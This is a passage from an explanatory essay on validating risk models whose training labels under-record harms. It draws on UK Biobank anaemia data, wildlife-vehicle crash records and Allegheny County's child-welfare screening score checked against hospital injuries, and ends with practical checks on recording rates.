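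Jeong and colleagues also tested a positive-unlabelled correction based on the measured chance of recording. It found more cases of kidney disease and anaemia than training on the uncorrected records did. But training directly on the blood tests worked as well or better for every condition, even when only a random 10 per cent of the training participants had results. A developer who can measure the true outcome for a random sample may therefore do better to use those measurements as labels than to estimate r(x) from them. However, a single blood test is not a diagnosis, and only 26 per cent of the unrecorded people with anaemia-range results who were later retested were still in that range.

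Some crash files contain harms that the institution recorded but failed to identify. In *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data*, Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues (2026) trained models on 4.9 million crash records from four American states to recognise collisions with animals from details such as the hour, lighting and number of vehicles. One of their estimators applies the Rogan–Gladen formula using the model's error rates instead of an officer's.

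For their main test, Bello and colleagues removed the animal label from half of Colorado's known wildlife collisions and used a maximum-likelihood method to estimate how many were missing. They estimated that the missing collisions made up 1.89 per cent of all crashes, and the true figure was 1.91. This accuracy depends on the test's design, because they removed the labels at random and treated the original ones as complete. When they trained a model on three states and applied it to a fourth, it estimated that animal collisions made up 1 to 3 per cent of crashes in Iowa instead of 14, and almost zero in Illinois instead of 5.3.

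The method also finds only collisions already in the file. Bello and colleagues cite Montana, where road crews counted 60,858 carcasses over a decade in which the highway patrol logged 23,718 collisions. They plan to check their estimates against carcass counts.

### A child-welfare score checked against hospital injuries

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool offers a rare check of a deployed risk score against an outcome from another institution. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use it when they decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. The score runs from 1 to 20 and estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*). Removal is a proxy label because it depends on what the agency discovers and what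 a judge decides. The first version also predicted whether somebody would report the family again, but the county dropped that label because new reports could reflect things other than serious abuse.

In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2020) linked 47,305 children reported to the county with records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. They compared children in the top 5 per cent of risk scores with those in the bottom half.

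| Hospital visits per 1,000 children | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Cancer served as a placebo because a maltreatment score should not predict it, and this score did not. If high-scoring children had simply used the hospital more, they would probably have had more cancer visits too, so the result is good evidence that the score reflects a real difference in danger and not only the agency's own habits.

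This study is weaker evidence about how accurate the score is. The data come from one hospital, and the probabilistic linkage may have missed some children more than others. The hospital records cover 2002 to 2015 and the reports 2010 to May 2016, so some children had years of hospital data before the report and little afterwards. An injury before the report could have prompted it. Diagnoses of abuse also depend on what doctors suspect, and doctors may be more suspicious of families already known to the agency.

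Injury also measures maltreatment poorly. In *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury*, Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert (2012) found a code related to maltreatment in only 3.2 per cent of 260,294 English hospital admissions of children under five with a fracture or a head or neck injury. Conversely, *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants* found that 70 per cent of the children it studied had no documented injury before doctors diagnosed maltreatment. A score that predicts injuries well could still miss most neglect.

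Later studies examined outcomes after agencies began using such scores. In a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, the gap between Black and White children in hospital admissions for injury narrowed by 56 per cent. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises work by Stanford researchers, who found smaller racial gaps in investigations and removals after the county introduced the tool. The researchers took all their outcomes from the agency's own records, so they could not tell whether children came to less harm.

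Critics object to more than the score's accuracy. In discussion groups that researchers held with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, participants said such tools extend surveillance, repeat existing racial bias and use money that could go to families. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which runs the tool and has an interest in defending it, replies that these concerns do not appear justified. Hospital data cannot settle the dispute about surveillance, because a score may rank danger correctly and still expose families to unnecessary investigations.

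### Checks before an estimate becomes a target

A developer should start with a validation sample that covers every group and situation the optimiser will compare. It should include people whom the record lists as unhurt and, through hospitals or surveys, people whom it omits. Checking only recorded serious injuries would repeat the mistake of checking only the postings labelled remote. Each group in the sample must also be large enough. To show that harms on route A are more than 1.25 times as likely to be recorded as harms on route B, a developer would need at least about 65 independently found harms on each route, even if the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. With that number, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio would on average only just exclude 1.25.

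The developer should use the sample to estimate a range for r(x) instead of a single value, allowing for missed links and for injuries that no source contains. The developer can then repeat the comparison at both ends of the range. If r lies between 0.65 and 0.75 on route A and between 0.35 and 0.50 on route B, the corrected harms are 9.3 to 10.8 on A and 11.2 to 16 on B, so A is safer throughout. If r on B could be as high as 0.60, B might have only 9.3 harms, and the evidence no longer shows which route is safer. The developer can then collect more data, or choose A because its worst case is 10.8 harms against 16 for B. The developer should test ranges for sensitivity and specificity in the same way.

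These checks are no longer valid once the recording changes. After North Dakota limited crash reports to crashes involving injury or death in 2013, its recorded wildlife collisions fell from 3,488 a year to 133, according to a study that Bello and colleagues cite. A cost function that still used the old r(x) would have treated almost all of that fall as an improvement in safety. The optimiser can also change r(x), for example by moving traffic to roads that police rarely patrol.

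Revalidating a model after deployment therefore requires new measurements of the true outcome, not just more of the same records. In the UK Biobank study, a developer who chose among the four anaemia models by how well they predicted later recorded diagnoses would have picked the one that was worst at detecting anaemia-range blood results at enrolment.

A comparison group that the system does not affect can also help show whether the system caused a change. In Allegheny County, the share of investigated children for whom the agency opened a case fell by 20 per cent after the tool's introduction. It also fell by 18.4 per cent among reports that the law requires the agency to investigate, where staff do not use the score, so most of the fall probably had another cause.
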